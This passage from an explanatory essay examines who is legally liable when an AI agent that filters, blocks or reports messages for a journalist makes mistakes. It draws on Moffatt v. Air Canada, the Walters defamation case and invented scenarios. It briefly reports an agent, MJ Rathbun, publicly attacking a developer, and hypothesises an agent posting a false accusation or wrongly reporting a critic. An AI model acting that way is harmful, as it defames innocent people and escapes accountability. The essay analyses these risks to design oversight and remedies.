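In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the airline's website, it gave no such discount after travel. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

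This was a small-claims decision in British Columbia and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Because it rested on the relationship between a company and its customer, it helps the journalist in a claim against her provider more than it helps a stranger whom her agent has harmed.

California bars a similar excuse by statute. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to both the journalist, as a user, and her provider, but they can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

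In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by a senior judge, published its final statement on AI liability in summer 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the panel believes existing contract and negligence law can handle most cases. The statement isn't binding, but judges will probably consult it. No court appears to have ruled yet on a protective agent's mistake, so the following paragraphs apply general rules to three invented cases.

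### A hidden threat

Suppose the agent quarantines a message from a man who says he will be waiting outside the journalist's office, and he attacks her there. The agent's provider could easily have foreseen this and added a separate alert for threats. She could have checked the quarantine, but she got the agent so that she wouldn't have to. The platform carried the message but may have had no reason to look at it.

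Her case against the provider is strongest if it advertised threat alerts, because *Moffatt* treats a careless, misleading statement to a customer as negligent misrepresentation. But the provider's contract might say that alerts can fail. Air Canada lost its contractual argument because it never produced the relevant terms, and a provider is unlikely to repeat that mistake.

She would also have to show that an alert would have made a difference, and civil courts normally require this to be more likely than not. If an alert would have given her a 40 per cent chance of avoiding the attack, she could lose even though the provider was careless. The taskforce says English law can relax this test where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to the same harm. Courts can also reduce damages if she was partly at fault, for example because she had switched the alerts off despite a clear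 warning.

Her newspaper may be liable too. Employers have a duty to provide a safe system of work, and they can't escape it by handing the job to somebody else. If the newspaper relied on the agent to protect its staff, the taskforce's reasoning suggests it could be liable even if it had chosen the agent carefully. A freelancer would have no employer to claim against.

### An innocent critic reported

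Now suppose a reader points out an error in her article, the agent reports him for harassment, and the platform suspends him for a week. The provider knows that its classifier makes such mistakes and could have required her to approve each report, which would have given her a chance to stop this one. But the platform had the last chance to prevent the mistake, because it could have read his comment before deciding to suspend him. Only the platform can now restore his account.

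California's rule would stop the journalist and her provider from blaming the AI, but it doesn't give the reader a legal claim. He would still need to show that somebody had committed a recognised legal wrong, and he isn't the provider's customer.

Someone falsely reported by an agent might have a claim for defamation. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes an influential summary of US law under which publication includes communicating a defamatory statement "by a negligent act" to one other person. A report that falsely accuses someone of making threats might therefore count if a moderator reads it. It is less clear whether it would count if only the platform's software processes it. Courts also often protect complaints made in good faith, and few people would sue over a week's suspension, so an appeal to the platform is a more realistic remedy.

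If the agent had only hidden or blocked him, he would probably have no claim, because the journalist doesn't have to read what he writes.

### A defamatory reply

The agent could do him more harm by replying in public that he is paid by the company she investigated. If that is false, he may have a defamation claim. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that in the United States he would have to show a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication, fault and damages. Courts also have to decide whether the AI system's owner, developer or deployer is the publisher.

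The taskforce suggests that in England a publisher is anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Someone who reviews the AI's output before publication is more likely to count as one, as is someone who uses AI to publish statements in the course of business. Approving a draft therefore increases the journalist's legal risk. She should still read the drafts, because letting the agent post unread replies in her name as part of her work might also make her liable, and she would lose the chance to delete the accusation.

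Her provider could have foreseen a false accusation too, particularly after MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, and could have barred the agent from making factual claims about named people. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that, under the taskforce's approach, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. The company that developed the underlying general-purpose model is less exposed, because Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that such developers won't usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee. In the US, Section 230 would generally protect the platform that carried the reply.

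In the best-known American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a man named Riehl that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that Walters lost partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about its accuracy, Riehl hadn't believed the claim and Walters couldn't prove fault. Readers of a reply posted under the journalist's name would see no such warning and would have more reason to believe it. The sums sought can also be large. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a company is seeking more than $100 million from Google over an allegedly invented statement that it says drove away customers. A federal court returned that case to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

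None of this helps a victim if the agent's operator is anonymous, as MJ Rathbun's was. The German research institute HIIG says in *The AI agent that bit back* that Matplotlib required a human contact to take responsibility for every code change, and that the agent's submission broke that rule. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that link each agent to an accountable person or company, probably through an anonymised identifier. That would suit people hiding from an abuser, as long as whoever held their real names disclosed them only under a court order.

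### The person acted against

Shambaugh could at least defend himself, because the agent that attacked him sent him a link to the attack. People whose messages are quarantined by a filtering agent don't find out. Those it blocks may notice, but they won't know whether the journalist or her software made the decision. Those it reports may hear from the platform without learning that an agent was involved.

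Fairness suggests telling them, but most of the people an agent acts against really are abusive. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure about a report. In the invented units that set the agent's thresholds earlier, reading an insult costs 1 and a wrongful report costs the innocent person 9. Even if notice undid all that harm, its average benefit would be only 0.05 × 9, or 0.45. The agent should send it only if

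0.95 × the harm of alerting an abuser < 0.45

Alerting an abuser would therefore have to harm the journalist less than about half as much as reading an insult does. That might be true if the abuser is a stranger who has already moved on, but not if he is a stalker who learns that she is watching him.

The platform is better placed to give notice, as EU law already requires, because it can explain its decision without naming her. This protects her less if the message was private, since the sender will know that only she received it. Before reporting someone she has marked as dangerous, the agent should tell her that he may find out, so she can delay the report until she is safe.

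The platform's staff could decide appeals against suspensions, and the journalist's editor could decide requests to lift a block. In either case, the journalist should not have to talk to the person appealing.

The agent can correct some mistakes without telling anyone. For example, its blocks could expire after 90 days unless the sender had made threats. If it had blocked 360 abusive people and 30 harmless ones, all 30 could write to her again once their blocks expired. If a tenth of the abusers came back, the agent would have 36 more messages to quarantine.

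The provider could also check reports at random, without waiting for complaints. Suppose its agents file 10,000 reports a month and staff review 400 of them. If 20 are wrong, the error rate is probably between 3 and 7 per cent, so between 300 and 700 people were wrongly reported that month. The provider could withdraw the 20 reports at once and look for others like them. Staff would have to read some of the journalist's messages to review reports, so the provider should ask her first.

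### Records that could settle a dispute

Much of the outcome in *Moffatt* depended on records. Moffatt had a screenshot of what the chatbot had written, while Air Canada offered no evidence of what the discounted fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. The table shows what an agent should record about each action, using the report against the innocent reader as an example.

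| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The journalist's policy, the provider's own instructions and the model version | Whether she asked for this or the provider caused it |
| Evidence seen | The reader's comment and the surrounding thread, as the agent retrieved them | Whether the agent misread the comment or lacked context |
| Action | The exact report, its recipient and the time | What the agent accused him of, and to whom |
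| Confidence | A score of 0.93 against a threshold of 0.90 | Whether the agent followed its own rule |
| Approval | Who approved the report, what the screen showed and for how long | Whether anybody really checked it |

The record should include the provider's instructions, because a conflict of interest may be visible only there. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, users who could read only their own requests would not have found the suggestion to favour certain airlines. Providers may want to keep such instructions secret, but they could give them to an independent auditor.

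Confidence scores become useful when somebody compares them with results. If an agent files 200 reports at about 95 per cent confidence, around 10 should be wrong. If reviewers find 40 wrong, the scores are too high and the provider should raise the threshold. The approval record can count for or against the journalist. It counts against her if, for example, it shows that she approved 20 reports in 30 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read them.

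A record of the model version and the original input would let an auditor rerun a decision and change one detail at a time to see what alters the result. This works only while the provider keeps the old model available.

The journalist should have her own copy of the records, since a provider facing a lawsuit has a reason to get rid of its copy. A third party could also hold a hash of the records. They contain other people's words, including those of readers who did nothing wrong, so the agent should delete routine entries after a fixed period and keep those connected with a threat, an appeal or a legal claim.
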